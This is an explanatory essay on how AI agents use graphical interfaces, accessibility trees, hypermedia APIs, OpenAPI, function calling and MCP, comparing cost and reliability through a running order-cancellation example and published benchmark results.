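# Do AI agents work better through self-describing machine interfaces than through screens made for people?

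## What makes an interface self-describing?

An AI agent is a language model that observes a system, chooses an action, sees the result and repeats until the task is done. An agent can act on a website or program through its graphical user interface (GUI), meaning the pages, windows, buttons and forms made for people, or through an application programming interface (API), a set of operations that one program offers to others. Some APIs are self-describing, which means they also provide a machine-readable list of their operations, what each one does and what inputs it takes. Their appeal is that an agent might use an unfamiliar service without a programmer first writing code to connect the two.

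*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that call an API with agents that operate a page, using the example of creating a meeting in Google Calendar. With valid credentials and the right endpoint (the address at which an API accepts a request), an agent can create the meeting in one call. An agent using the page has to open the calendar, find the form, fill in several fields and click a button. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the API is faster and more reliable where one exists. The page allows a wider range of tasks, because an agent can operate whatever is visible there, even if no developer has published an API operation for it.

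### The agent loop

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop formally. At step t, the model receives its instructions, the current observation oₜ and some earlier observations and actions, and it selects an action aₜ. The action moves the service into a new state, sₜ₊₁. The agent then gets an observation of that state, oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁), and the cycle repeats until the agent ends the task or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the paper's tests.

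Interfaces differ in the function Ω, which turns the state, such as the rows in a shop's database, into what the agent observes. The agent receives only Ω's output, which could be a picture, a long text, a short text or a data record. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) use the word harness for the software around the model that prepares observations, offers actions and handles retries. They argue that any reported score belongs to the whole configuration, since a different harness can change the result even with the same model.

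The usual ways for an agent to observe a web page are a screenshot, the page's HTML and its accessibility tree. Kulikowski and More describe all three in *Build agent-friendly websites*, part of Google's advice to web developers. A screenshot preserves colour, size and position. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* that it doesn't show the contents of a closed menu. HTML, the markup from which the browser builds the page, includes those contents, but also a great deal that is irrelevant to the task. Models read text in units called tokens, and providers charge by the token. Lù and colleagues put the longest pages at over a million tokens and estimate that reading such pages in full could cost about $40 for one 20-step task.

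The accessibility tree is much shorter than the page's HTML. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026), a draft from the main standards body for the web, defines it as a structure that the browser creates in parallel to the page. Each object in the tree has a role, such as button or menu item, as well as states and properties, including a short name. Browsers build the tree for screen readers and other assistive software. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) describes a text box for entering a weight that took over 100 lines of HTML but two lines in the tree.

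An agent that calls an API gets none of these. It gets a data record, which is a set of named fields and values with no page around it.

An agent's actions also depend on the interface. In a browser, the agent clicks, types, opens addresses and switches tabs, and automation software carries out these actions. With an API, it names an operation and fills in the inputs. A terminal agent writes and runs commands or code, which may call an API many times in a single step. A hybrid agent can switch between an API and the web page.

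### One order in three forms

Suppose a shopper wants to cancel order 1042 in an online shop. Adobe's *Order Cancellation*, part of the documentation for its shop software, describes the steps. The shopper selects the order, picks a reason and submits a form. The cancellation takes effect at once for a logged-in customer, but a guest must also click a link in a confirmation email. These options appear only if the shop's owner has enabled cancellation.

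A browser might turn that page into the following accessibility tree, here in the notation of Playwright's *Snapshots*, the manual for a browser-automation tool:

```
- heading "Order 1042" [level=1] [ref=e3]
- text: Paid, not yet shipped
- combobox "Reason for cancelling" [ref=e7]
- button "Cancel order" [ref=e9]
- link "Back to my orders" [ref=e11]
```

Each "ref" is a handle. To press the button, the agent sends a click command with the target e9, without having to work out where the button is on the screen. The handles expire when the page changes, so the agent then needs a new tree.

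As a bare API call, the same job could look like this:

```
PUT /orders/1042
{ "status_id": 5 }
```

PUT is the web's standard request for updating a record. Any program can parse these two lines, but nobody could tell from them that they cancel an order. BigCommerce's *List Order Statuses*, a documentation page from a company that runs software for online shops, lists fifteen status codes, including 4 for Refunded, 5 for Cancelled and 10 for Completed. A caller who confuses 4 with 5 still sends a valid request. BigCommerce notes elsewhere in its documentation that certain statuses trigger notification emails, but nothing in the call shows this.

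### Four properties that come apart

The fact that a program can read an interface doesn't mean that an agent can find out how to use it and do everything with it. The order separates these two claims fairly clearly.

An interface is machine-readable if it has a fixed format that a program can parse without interpreting a visual layout. The bare call meets this definition. Kulikowski and More also call screenshots machine-readable, but a screenshot doesn't meet the narrower definition used here, because a vision model has to infer from pixels where the button is and what it does.

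The bare call is not self-describing, though. By contrast, Shopify's *Cancel an order* documents an operation named orderCancel, which requires a refund method, a choice about restocking the goods, and a reason. The inputs also include an optional notice to the customer, and an accompanying description lists the operation's effects. A caller therefore cannot cancel an order without learning that someone has to decide about the refund, which the number 5 does not indicate.

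A good description helps an agent only if the agent has it. An operation is discoverable at run time if a client can find it while using the service, without anyone having programmed it in beforehand. BigCommerce describes its orders API in a separate machine-readable file (OpenAPI is the usual standard for such files), so someone has to give the agent the file, or the agent has to know where to find it. The API itself is partly discoverable because one endpoint lists the status codes with their names. A client that already knows about this endpoint can learn from it that 5 means Cancelled. An ordinary web page makes operations fairly easy to discover, since an agent that has never visited the shop can open an order and find a button when it applies. Hypermedia, an older idea for machine interfaces, puts links and forms into data responses for the same purpose.

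Coverage is the share of what a person can do in the software that the machine interface also allows. A shop could publish a well-described, easily found operation for looking up orders but none for cancelling them, and its interface would then be no use to a shopper who wants to cancel. Lù and colleagues think such gaps are normal, since web APIs offer far fewer actions than pages do and typically lack operations for things like sorting the list of products on display. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which compares terminal agents with browser agents on workplace software, finds gaps where an effect exists only in the browser session, where the page computes information that the service does not store, and where a single control on the page has no matching endpoint. For instance, the code-hosting platform GitLab displays certain totals on its pages, which a browser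 agent can read but a terminal agent has to reconstruct from the project's history.

### Many GUI agents already read text

Experiments often compare "GUI agents" with "API agents", but the two are less distinct than the labels suggest. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) sorts web agents by what they read: screenshots, the page's underlying structure, or the accessibility tree. Only the screenshot readers depend mainly on how a page looks. OpenAI's Atlas browser, since retired, interpreted pages through the labels and roles that support screen readers, according to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*. In tests by Enomoto and colleagues, the agent filled in a text box with a command closer to an API call than to a mouse action. The command had the form fill('12', 'hello'), where 12 identifies the box.

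So the contrast is one of degree, and the differences can be large. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three kinds of website in six designs each, most of them typical of a different era of the web, and gave agents the same goals on all of them. Qwen-3 VL 8B completed 24.3% of tasks with HTML, 23.0% with the accessibility tree and 0.6% with plain screenshots. The gap was smaller for Gemma-3 12B, which completed 18.3% with the tree and 8.8% with screenshots. Both are small open models, far behind the leading ones of 2026, and I would not use their screenshot scores to predict those of stronger models. But the term "GUI agent" covers both the agent that scored 23.0% and the one that scored 0.6%, so a study's finding that an API beats "the GUI" means little unless we know what input the GUI agent received.

 

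The tree is also an imperfect copy of the page. *Region4Web* (2026) notes that pages drawn on a canvas, or built from markup without proper roles, give weaker cues. It also notes that trees are consistently good in WebArena, a popular set of replica websites for testing agents, but vary in quality across real sites. Vardanyan found unlabelled buttons even in well-known form builders. If the shop's cancel button were an icon without a label, line four of the tree above might read only "button". Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends going back to screenshots for maps, image editors and custom controls without labels.

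Overlapping elements cause a subtler problem. Under the W3C draft's rules, an element behind another object does not count as hidden, so it stays in the tree. If the shop opens a confirmation box over the order page, the tree may still list the buttons underneath, and an agent may try to click one. Enomoto and colleagues saw fewer of these blocked clicks when they gave models HTML that included the stacking order of elements. The more compact tree did not always produce better results than HTML. On WorkArena L1, a set of 330 office tasks, GPT-5.1's success rate at high reasoning effort rose from 55.8% with the tree to 73.3% with HTML. The smaller gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%, and with the longer HTML it more often named elements that did not exist.

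### What "easier for an agent" means

GPT-5.1 used more than eight times as much input to complete those extra tasks, going from 6,720 to 56,653 tokens per step. Whether HTML was "easier" depends on whether that means completing more tasks or spending less money and time. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* reports the same split between accuracy and token use. Browser agents used 1.5 to 20.8 times as many tokens as terminal agents in all but one task category, including categories where the browser agents were more accurate.

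An interface can also be easier in the sense that it needs no integration work beforehand, which benchmark scores mostly leave out. The single call to Google Calendar is simple once someone has found the endpoint, obtained credentials and given the model a description of the operation. The page needs much less preparation. When researchers connect an API by hand before the test, they can measure completion and cost, but not how the agent would have done with a service that no one had prepared.

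Completion is usually reported as a success rate, the percentage of test tasks that end in the required result. A sound test of the order task would check the shop's records to confirm that order 1042 was cancelled and nothing else changed, instead of trusting the agent's report. An agent that succeeds once may still fail on later attempts. Zhu and Cai show that if an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt and its errors are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability pᵏ. At 90% per attempt, five successes in a row happen about 59% of the time.

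Token use is roughly the number of model calls times the tokens per call, and an interface can change either. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares command-line access with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a server lists operations for a model to call. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the model Qwen3-14B made 46.9 calls per task on the command line and 57.1 with MCP, at almost the same tokens per call. In WebShop, a simulated shop, MCP cut the same model's calls from 14.2 to 9.6 and its tokens per call from about 4,260 to 3,230. Neither result justifies a general claim that MCP uses more tokens or fewer.

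Those figures come from a matched comparison, in which the same model attempts the same tasks with the same operations available, and only the form of the interface changes. Without matching, an API agent might do worse because its API lacked a cancel operation, and the result would look like evidence that APIs are worse in general.

Comparisons between interfaces also need to use the same harness. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran one software task through seven harnesses and five models. Even with no MCP tools attached, the five harnesses that support MCP cost between 5 and 28 times as much as the two that do not. Agents given MCP tools used them exclusively in only six of 21 runs, so a score recorded for one interface may partly reflect the use of another.

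Even a well-matched experiment is narrow in scope. To equalise the operations, researchers have to exclude whatever only one interface can do, and they do the integration work for both before the test starts. The result therefore omits differences in what each interface can do and how much preparation it needs, though these may determine which interface works better for a real shopper.

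## Could a program use an unfamiliar service by following its links?

Hypermedia was supposed to let a new client use an API without the usual preparation. The client would need only a starting address, and every response would contain links and forms for whatever the client could do next, as a web page does for a person. The idea is about as old as the web, and most API designers had abandoned it long before language models could call an API. Since 2025, several API specialists have argued that language models now make it workable.

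### REST and the uniform interface

The idea comes from the 2000 doctoral dissertation of Roy Fielding, who co-wrote the web's HTTP standard. Its fifth chapter, *Representational State Transfer (REST)*, describes an architectural style for systems like the web. Fielding starts with a system that has no constraints and adds them one at a time, noting the benefits and drawbacks of each. For example, one constraint requires every request to contain all the information the server needs to understand it. The server then doesn't need to remember earlier requests, so it can handle more clients, but clients have to send some data repeatedly.

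What distinguishes REST from other styles, according to Fielding, is its uniform interface. All services follow the same general conventions, whatever they do, so one client can in principle work with many of them. The uniform interface consists of four constraints:

- Every resource has an identifier, usually a web address. A resource is anything that a link could refer to, such as an order or today's weather in Los Angeles.
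- Clients read and change resources through representations, which are documents showing a resource's current or intended state.
- Messages are self-descriptive. They use standard methods, such as GET for retrieving and POST for submitting, and standard formats, which Fielding calls media types.
- Hypermedia is the engine of application state (HATEOAS for short). The client moves through a task by choosing among the links and forms in the representations it has received.

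Fielding defines a resource R as a function M_R(t), which maps each time t to a set of values. "The shopper's latest order" and "order 1042" may be the same purchase today and different purchases next week, so they are two resources. Only the meaning of the mapping has to stay the same. A client can keep using a link to the latest order even when it points to a different order.

"Self-descriptive" here applies to a single message and has a narrower meaning than "self-describing," which applies to a whole interface. Any program that handles a self-descriptive message can process it correctly without knowing about the application. For example, a cache can store and reuse the response to a GET request whether the response is about orders or the weather. The bare PUT call for order 1042 meets this standard reasonably well, even though it is not self-describing.

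Fielding notes that a client that works by following links (HATEOAS) exactly matches a browser, with a person choosing the links. He also allows for clients that run without a person. His examples are an indexing robot, a personal agent looking for data that meets certain criteria, and a program that checks for broken links or modified content. These clients mainly read information, and none has to make a decision such as whether to cancel an order.

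### Order 1042 as hypermedia

Suppose that order 1042 is still unpaid this time, and that the shop accepts cancellations only until payment. A client that has never used the shop has its entry address and can parse the format of its responses. It would proceed as follows:

1. The client requests the entry address. The response contains links named "products", "orders" and "help".
2. The client follows "orders" and receives a list with a link for each order.
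3. The client follows the link for order 1042 and receives the record below.

```
{ "order": 1042, "status": "awaiting payment",
  "forms": [
    { "name": "pay",    "method": "POST",
      "href": "/p/8f3a", "fields": ["card_token"] },
    { "name": "cancel", "method": "POST",
      "href": "/x/77d0", "fields": ["reason"] } ] }
```

4. The client fills in a reason and sends it to the address in the "cancel" form. The response shows the cancelled order, along with any links that now apply.

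If the shopper had paid first, the third step would have produced a different record:

```
{ "order": 1042, "status": "paid",
  "links": [
    { "name": "receipt", "href": "/r/1042" } ] }
```

The addresses look odd on purpose. The client copies them from the response instead of having them written into its code, so the shop can change `/x/77d0` without breaking the client.

The client also doesn't need its own copy of the shop's cancellation policy, because the shop sends the "cancel" form only before payment. *HATEOAS*, from the project behind the hypermedia library htmx, gives a similar example with a bank account. An account holding $100 comes with links for deposits, withdrawals, transfers and closing the account. Once it is overdrawn, only the deposits link remains. A typical API would send a data record with the status "overdrawn", and the client's programmer would have to look up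 in the documentation what an overdrawn customer can still do.

Links alone don't give a client enough information, as htmx also points out. A link named "deposits" doesn't specify which HTTP method to use or which values to send. A form specifies both, so "pay" and "cancel" above are forms, while "receipt" needs only a link.

The shop could later add an action, such as changing the delivery address, and every client would get the new form in the shop's next response. However, a client might not be able to use the form sensibly.

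### Why most APIs dropped the links

By 2008, developers were calling almost any API that used HTTP a REST API. In *REST APIs must be hypertext-driven*, Fielding (2008) complained that one such API was really RPC (remote procedure call), where a client calls operations that its programmer already knows about. Under Fielding's rules, a client should start with only an initial address and an understanding of standard media types, then proceed only by choosing among options the server has sent. Fielding also wrote that designers must not define fixed addresses for clients to rely on, and should spend almost all of their descriptive effort on media types and link names.

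Developers mostly carried on as before. The next day, autarch (2008) replied in *But I Like Docs, Roy!* that the idea was appealing in theory but very problematic in practice, partly because it seemed to forbid documentation that lists addresses and parameters. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, tried hypermedia for the API of the project-management service Basecamp. According to *How REST Became a Buzzword* (2026), he found it of little benefit, and in 2012 he called hypermedia APIs "completely overblown". He had talked to Fielding in person, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the idea.

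Leonard Richardson devised a scale that ranks APIs by how much of REST they use, with hypermedia at the top, level 3. In htmx's *An interview with Leonard Richardson*, he agrees that most APIs have stayed at level 2. He explains that everyone understands web addresses and that developers need to understand HTTP for performance reasons, which is enough for level 2. Developers have no comparable reason to adopt level 3. Elsewhere, htmx notes that people who mention REST today nearly always mean an API that sends plain data records over HTTP.

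This was probably a reasonable choice at the time. Hypermedia mainly benefits clients that weren't written for a particular service, and apart from browsers there were very few of those. A programmer who writes a client for one shop has to read about its orders anyway, and can find the addresses in the same documentation. Links save this programmer little, while the shop's developers have to design and maintain them. Nordic APIs' *HATEOAS*, an article from an organisation for API practitioners, says that most developers would rather avoid that extra complexity. As htmx's *Hypermedia Clients* argues, adding links to the data also achieves little unless the client can use them.

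### Following a link without understanding it

Even with perfect links, a program could follow one named "cancel" without any information about what cancelling means or whether it serves the user's goal. On many web pages, a "Cancel" button closes a form and leaves the order untouched. A person can usually tell what the button does from the rest of the page, but a program that searches for the word cannot. The program also has no basis for judging whether cancelling would help a shopper who wants a later delivery date. A browser doesn't need this understanding because it only displays the links and a person chooses among them.

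Fielding's replies to readers of the post don't fully explain how a program could use an unfamiliar service. Fielding (2008) says that the client, whether a person or an agent, has to decide which step to take. The purpose of a POST request should be clear from where the client found the address, through some combination of standard link names and text for people to read. A conventional program in 2008 could use the standard names but not the text. In the commentary *Roy Fielding’s REST dissertation*, a developer asks how anyone could write a client for a specific API without hard-coding some knowledge of what it deals with.

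In practice, programmers hard-coded how hypermedia clients responded to particular terms. *Signifiers as a First-class Abstraction in Hypermedia Multi-Agent Systems* (Vachtsevanou, Mayer and colleagues, 2023) describes clients that look for such terms and run ready-made logic when they find them. The paper compares this to an agent that reflexively picks up any item near it. Such a client can handle a new address for a familiar action, but it cannot work out how an unfamiliar action might be useful.

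### Meaning in formal vocabularies

Researchers working on the Semantic Web, a proposed web of data with machine-readable meaning, tried to publish the missing information along with the service. They used formal vocabularies called ontologies, which define concepts and the relations between them. A shop could mark its form with a shared identifier for "cancel a purchase" and state that the order must be unpaid beforehand and will be void afterwards. A client with the goal "order 1042 is void" could then deduce which form to use, even if the shop had named it "withdraw".

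*The Pragmatic Proof* (2015) gives an algorithm that combines this kind of inference with hypermedia. A reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from formal rules, receives an initial state, a goal, rules that describe the API's operations, and background knowledge. It constructs a proof that the goal is reachable, in which some steps stand for API calls the client has not yet made. The client makes one call for which it has all the details, then runs the reasoner again with the response. In the worked example, the first proof contains two calls. The client uploads an image and receives links to its comments and its thumbnail. The next proof contains only one call, and the client gets its address from a link in that response.

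This would solve the problem of meaning and let the client plan ahead, but only if someone had written the rules, and few services had any. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, blame the high cost of annotating data and the difficulty of getting many parties to agree on ontologies. By their count, the share of computer science publications on "semantic web service" peaked in 2008, at 142.5 per 100,000. They think the main bottleneck was that agents lacked the general reasoning to do anything valuable enough to justify the annotation. Wright (2024), in *Here's Charlie!*, quotes a 2006 article in which supporters of the Semantic Web conceded that some commentators already considered it a failure because agents had not arrived on a large scale.

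### The argument for a revival

Language models can use the text written for people in Fielding's scheme, which earlier programs couldn't. Matthews (2025), in *Could AI Bring About a Hypermedia Renaissance?*, thinks hypermedia APIs failed because a developer had to understand what an "activate" link did before using it sensibly. If a model can work that out from a description, the developer isn't needed. Matthews would even drop the data format. A response could be a plain English statement that user 123 is pending activation, followed by a list of available actions and their addresses. Petrova and colleagues describe the broader change as a shift of meaning from the data into the model.

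Other advocates focus more on how hypermedia would narrow the model's choices. Darrel Miller, an API architect at Microsoft quoted by Nordic APIs, argues that it carries forward the results of earlier choices and limits the tools that might be useful next. Ordinary function calling and MCP already give a model descriptions of the available operations, but Miller says they don't use the application's current state to decide which ones are relevant. For order 1042, hypermedia would update the list of actions when the shopper pays, instead of always offering "pay", "cancel" and "receipt". Mike Amundsen, another API specialist, has built a framework called GRAIL in which a client starts without prior knowledge, tries actions, learns from failures what it still needs, and continues.

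Tom Akehurst, co-founder of the software company WireMock, observes in the same article that agents already follow this process on ordinary websites. He seems to be right, since an agent that reads a page, clicks "Cancel order" and reads the next page is using hypermedia in Fielding's sense. A language model has also navigated Wikipedia towards a goal stated in ordinary language, using only the markup of each page. So a model can almost certainly choose links by their meaning, at least some of the time. It is still unclear whether an agent would do better with a hypermedia API than with the web page or a plain list of operations.

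But a model's interpretation is less exact than a formal vocabulary. Wright gives the example of a flight at "10 o'clock", which could leave in the morning or the evening. In Wright's prototype assistant, language models handle the conversation and propose meeting times, while formal rules check for calendar conflicts and for the user's confirmation. Vachtsevanou, Lemée and colleagues, in *A Vision for LLM-based Interaction Assistance for Autonomous Agents*, also want to combine the two, keeping the formal descriptions and using language models to fill gaps that people have so far filled with common sense. For the shop, this might mean letting a model interpret the word "cancel" but still sending the refund as an exact amount in a named field.

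### What following links costs

Following links takes more steps than choosing from a flat list of operations. With a flat list, an agent can cancel order 1042 by calling the cancel operation at once and then reading the result. If it starts from the shop's entry address, it must open the list of orders and then the order itself before it can cancel. Each step adds a request to the shop, and normally another call to the model. Fielding accepted some inefficiency in exchange for a uniform interface, since general formats can't suit every application equally well. Caching and bookmarks reduce the extra work for a returning client, but they don't help on a first visit.

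More steps don't always mean more tokens. Let B be the tokens in the agent's instructions, C the tokens in a flat list of operations, d the tokens of data in each response, and h the tokens that links and forms add to it. Assume that the harness sends the instructions, the flat list and all earlier responses with every model call. An agent that makes m calls with the flat list then reads this many tokens in total:

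m(B + C) + d · m(m − 1)/2

An agent that makes n calls with hypermedia reads:

nB + (d + h) · n(n − 1)/2

This example uses round, illustrative figures of B = 1,000, d = 100 and h = 200, with 100 tokens for each operation in the flat list. Cancelling the order takes two model calls with the list and five with hypermedia, counting the last call to read the result. Hypermedia then uses 8,000 input tokens, compared with 4,100 for a list of 10 operations and 22,100 for a list of 100. The two approaches break even at about 30 operations. A small shop would therefore save no tokens with hypermedia, but a large service might save many. In long tasks the advantage shrinks and can disappear, because the agent rereads the extra links in every earlier response, and the number of tokens it rereads grows with the square of the number of calls.

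Planning ahead is a more serious difficulty. The unpaid order comes with "pay" and "cancel", but the response doesn't indicate that paying will remove "cancel". An agent might pay immediately to secure the goods, intending to cancel if it finds a better offer, and then find only a receipt. A flat list could have stated in its description of "cancel" that only unpaid orders can be cancelled. Vachtsevanou, Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that agents that plan may need to know about actions that are not currently possible.

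Models may also have had less practice with hypermedia APIs. Few public services adopted them, so the training data probably contain many more examples of fixed calls copied from documentation. But the data also contain vast numbers of HTML links and forms, so this objection mainly applies to less common formats, and its practical importance is unclear.

### Demonstrations with hypermedia agents

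Signifiers are one possible answer to the planning problem. In design, a signifier is a visible cue to what someone can do with an object. Vachtsevanou, Mayer and colleagues apply the term to machine-readable cues. Each of their signifiers specifies a behaviour, the abilities an agent should have, a recommended context, and how relevant the cue is (its salience). A filter in the environment compares each signifier with a profile of the agent and passes it on only if the agent has all the listed abilities and the situation matches the recommended context closely enough to exceed a threshold.

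Their example is a robotic arm with an action for closing its gripper. When the gripper is open, the basic signifier recommends this action to agents that can log in as operators. An agent that works from ready-made plans gets a version tied to its current goals, such as moving an item within the arm's reach. An agent that constructs its own plans gets a version with preconditions and effects, so it can reason about later steps too. The prototype has one agent of each kind, and neither uses a language model. It shows that the filter can be built, but the environment's designers had to anticipate what kinds of agents would arrive and write suitable descriptions for them.

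An agent can also learn what an action means by trying it many times. Beaumont and Collier (2024), in *Do you want to play a game?*, built a tic-tac-toe API with a single entry address. An agent registers there and receives a game number, a link to the board and a form for each possible move. Its code contains no addresses for the moves. The agent plays complete games and learns by reinforcement which moves lead to better results, with a positive reward for a win, a negative one for a loss and zero for a draw. A second agent that could ask the first for advice needed, on average, less time and fewer games to reach a set level of reward.

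That comparison measures the value of advice, since both agents used the same hypermedia API. The experiment does show that a program can learn to act through links and forms without a language model. But the agents learned in a safe game that they could replay as often as necessary, and a shopper would not want an agent to learn what cancelling does by cancelling real orders.

### Thing Descriptions and the drone study

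The Web of Things, a set of W3C standards for connected devices, comes closer to practical use with language models. Its central document, the Thing Description, is a machine-readable file that lists the properties, actions and events of a device or service, along with the inputs and technical details for using them. *Affordance Representation and Recognition for Autonomous Agents* (Gidey, Huber and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents find and read these files at run time. In its example, an agent booking a hotel room follows a link named "Smart Room Controls", receives a Thing Description and learns that it can set the thermostat. The paper reports no experiment, and it warns that a badly written description can cause errors.

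Thing Descriptions are only partly hypermedia in the sense of the order example. An agent can get addresses and inputs from them, but a description normally lists all of a device's actions, including those that make no sense in the device's current state.

Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, tested language models with this approach. They simulated a swarm of ten drones, gave each a Thing Description, and put the descriptions in a searchable directory. The models worked through an MCP gateway with four general tools, for finding devices, reading a property, changing a property and calling an action. None of these tools was specific to drones, so the models had to use the descriptions to find operations such as taking off. Six models attempted each of four missions ten times, for a total of 240 runs.

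In two of the missions, the drones had to cover an area of 400 by 300 metres, once with a tool that calculated good positions and once without it. In another, they had to form a star without colliding. In the irrigation mission, they had to fly within range of four ground sensors, collect the readings, and start irrigation only if a rule about humidity and temperature required it. The success rates for four of the models were as follows.

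| Model | Area, with planning tool | Area, without planning tool | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The other two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, did poorly throughout and failed every irrigation run. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the absolute rates matter less than the reasons for failure.

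The two area columns are not comparable because Iannoli and colleagues used different criteria. With the planning tool, all drones had to reach their positions, land and disarm. Without it, a run passed if at least one drone took off and landed inside the area and no drones collided. So GPT 5.2's rise from 20% with the tool to 100% without it doesn't show that the planning tool was harmful. In several runs with the tool, the model got the drones to their positions but failed to shut them down properly.

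Many of the failures had little to do with finding operations. In the irrigation mission, GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs, so they could evidently use the descriptions. But each made the correct irrigation decision in only 40% of runs. GPT 5.2 tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek V3.2 tended not to irrigate when it should have. GLM 4.7 collected every reading and always decided correctly. It failed once, because it stopped before all the drones had landed and disarmed.

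Iannoli and colleagues show that language models can operate devices through descriptions they look up during the task, at least with a good deal of help. The models' instructions explained how to use the Web of Things, the harness prompted them when they stalled or tried to stop too early, and some models had extra tools for routine jobs. The researchers also conclude that typed tools and Web of Things descriptions are essential for reliable execution. Their experiment cannot establish this, because no run replaced the Thing Descriptions with an alternative such as a hand-written list of drone commands.

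### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare how the same language model uses the same service through hypermedia and through a flat list of operations. The case for using hypermedia with language models therefore rests on argument and demonstrations.

In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, the nearest controlled test, Babu and Iyer (2026) varied the number of tools a model could see at each step. They created 100 artificial tools, mainly for calendars, email and files, with distractors from other fields. Each tool came with a list of the information it required and the information it produced. Before every step, a filter searched for the shortest chain of tools from the current state to the goal and showed the model only the first tool in that chain. For example, if a user asks to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM, the model first sees only the search tool, because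 the update tool requires an event number that the agent doesn't have yet. Once the search has produced the number, the model sees only the update tool.

The main test had 102 tasks and four models, with 2,448 runs across the different ways of selecting tools. The filter reduced token use by about 90% compared with showing the models all 100 tools. Its overall success rate matched that of the best alternative based on the same chains of requirements and effects.

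This supports Miller's point that a list adapted to the current state can bring large savings. But the filter uses the user's goal to make some of the agent's choices. It would hide "pay" from a shopper who wanted to cancel, whereas a hypermedia client would see both forms and have to choose. Babu and Iyer also tested a filter that shows every tool whose required information is available. That is closer to what a hypermedia server does, but the 90% saving is for the goal-directed filter. Both filters also require someone to write down the requirements of all 100 tools in advance, which is the sort of preparation that hypermedia was meant to avoid.

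The test has another limitation that matters for order 1042. In Babu and Iyer's model of a task, each tool adds information to the agent's state and none removes any, so an action that is possible at one step stays possible at every later step. The benchmark therefore cannot include a payment that makes cancellation impossible, although a server-supplied list of actions should be most useful for changes of that kind.

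## How do today's schema-based layers describe a service to a model?

Most services that support agents publish a list of operations instead of sending links and forms with each response. Each operation has a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that formally specifies the names, types and permitted values of its inputs. Since 2023, model providers, browser makers and researchers have built several layers around such lists. The layers differ mainly in where the list is kept, how an agent gets it, and whether it changes when a shopper pays for order 1042. The examples below keep the hypermedia shop's rule that an order can be cancelled only until it is paid for.

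### An OpenAPI entry

OpenAPI is older than the other layers. It grew out of Swagger, a format for documenting web APIs, and a Linux Foundation project has maintained it since 2015. In an OpenAPI file, the shop's entry for cancelling might look like this:

```
/orders/{order_id}/cancel:
  post:
    operationId: cancel_order
    description: Cancel an order. Works only before payment.
    parameters:
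      - name: order_id
        in: path
        required: true
        schema: { type: integer }
    requestBody:
      required: true
      content:
        application/json:
          schema:
            type: object
            properties:
              reason:
                type: string
                enum: [changed_mind, wrong_item, too_slow]
            required: [reason]
    responses:
      "200": { description: The order is now cancelled. }
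      "409": { description: The shopper has already paid. }
```

The schema permits three reasons, so a program can reject a call with the reason "bored" before sending it. The program can't tell from the schema whether order 1042 is still unpaid. The requirement that an order be unpaid appears only in the description and in the text for code 409, which HTTP servers return when a request conflicts with the current state of a record.

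Before language models, programs used the formal parts of such a file, for example to generate client code. A language model can also use the file's plain-language sentences.

OpenAPI also has a feature called links, which is a little like hypermedia. The file's author can state that a value from one operation's response serves as an input to another, so the entry for viewing an order could point to the one for cancelling it. But the author writes the link into the file once, so it would still be there after the shopper had paid. The OpenAPI specification states that a link doesn't guarantee that the caller can use the operation.

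### Function calling

A model needs some way to request an operation from such a list. OpenAI added one, called function calling, to its API in June 2023, and other providers followed. It works in a loop:

1. A developer gives the harness a list of functions, each with a name, a description and an input schema.
2. The harness sends this list to the model along with the shopper's request.
3. The model returns either ordinary text or the name of a function with its arguments, such as `cancel_order` with the order number 1042 and the reason "changed_mind".
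4. The harness sends the actual request to the shop.
5. The harness adds the shop's response to the conversation and calls the model again.

The model never contacts the shop directly. A developer can generate the function from the OpenAPI entry, using its `operationId` as the name and merging the order number and the reason into one schema. The address and credentials stay in the harness. The documented errors tend to be left out because a function definition usually has no field for them. Unless the description includes the rule that an order can be cancelled only before payment, the model gets that information from a failed call.

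Function calling doesn't specify where the list of functions comes from. In 2023, developers mostly wrote it separately for each application. If ten applications each use the same twenty services, developers could have to write 200 integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one implementation, or 30 in total.

### MCP from the list to the result

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 to fill this gap. An MCP server offers operations, called tools, and often wraps an existing API. An MCP client, part of the harness, fetches and calls these tools.

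The current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and it changed how the exchange begins. A client previously had to open a session and, on remote servers that issued a session number, quote it in every later request. The change list from Model Context Protocol (2026) removes both the opening handshake and the session. Every request now states the protocol version and the client's capabilities. Under this revision, an exchange goes as follows:

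1. The client starts with the server's address, which a user or developer has usually entered in its settings. It may ask for the server's supported versions and capabilities, but it can skip this step.
2. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools and specifies how long the client may reuse the list.
3. The harness places the tools' names, descriptions and schemas in the model's context.
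4. The model chooses a tool, and the client sends a `tools/call` request with the name and arguments.
5. The server performs the operation and returns text, structured data or both, which the harness passes to the model.
6. If the list changes, the server can notify any client that has opened a stream for such notices. The client then requests the list again.

In the server's list, the tool for cancelling might look like this:

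```
{ "name": "cancel_order",
  "description": "Cancel an order. Works only before payment.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "reason": { "type": "string",
        "enum": ["changed_mind", "wrong_item", "too_slow"] } },
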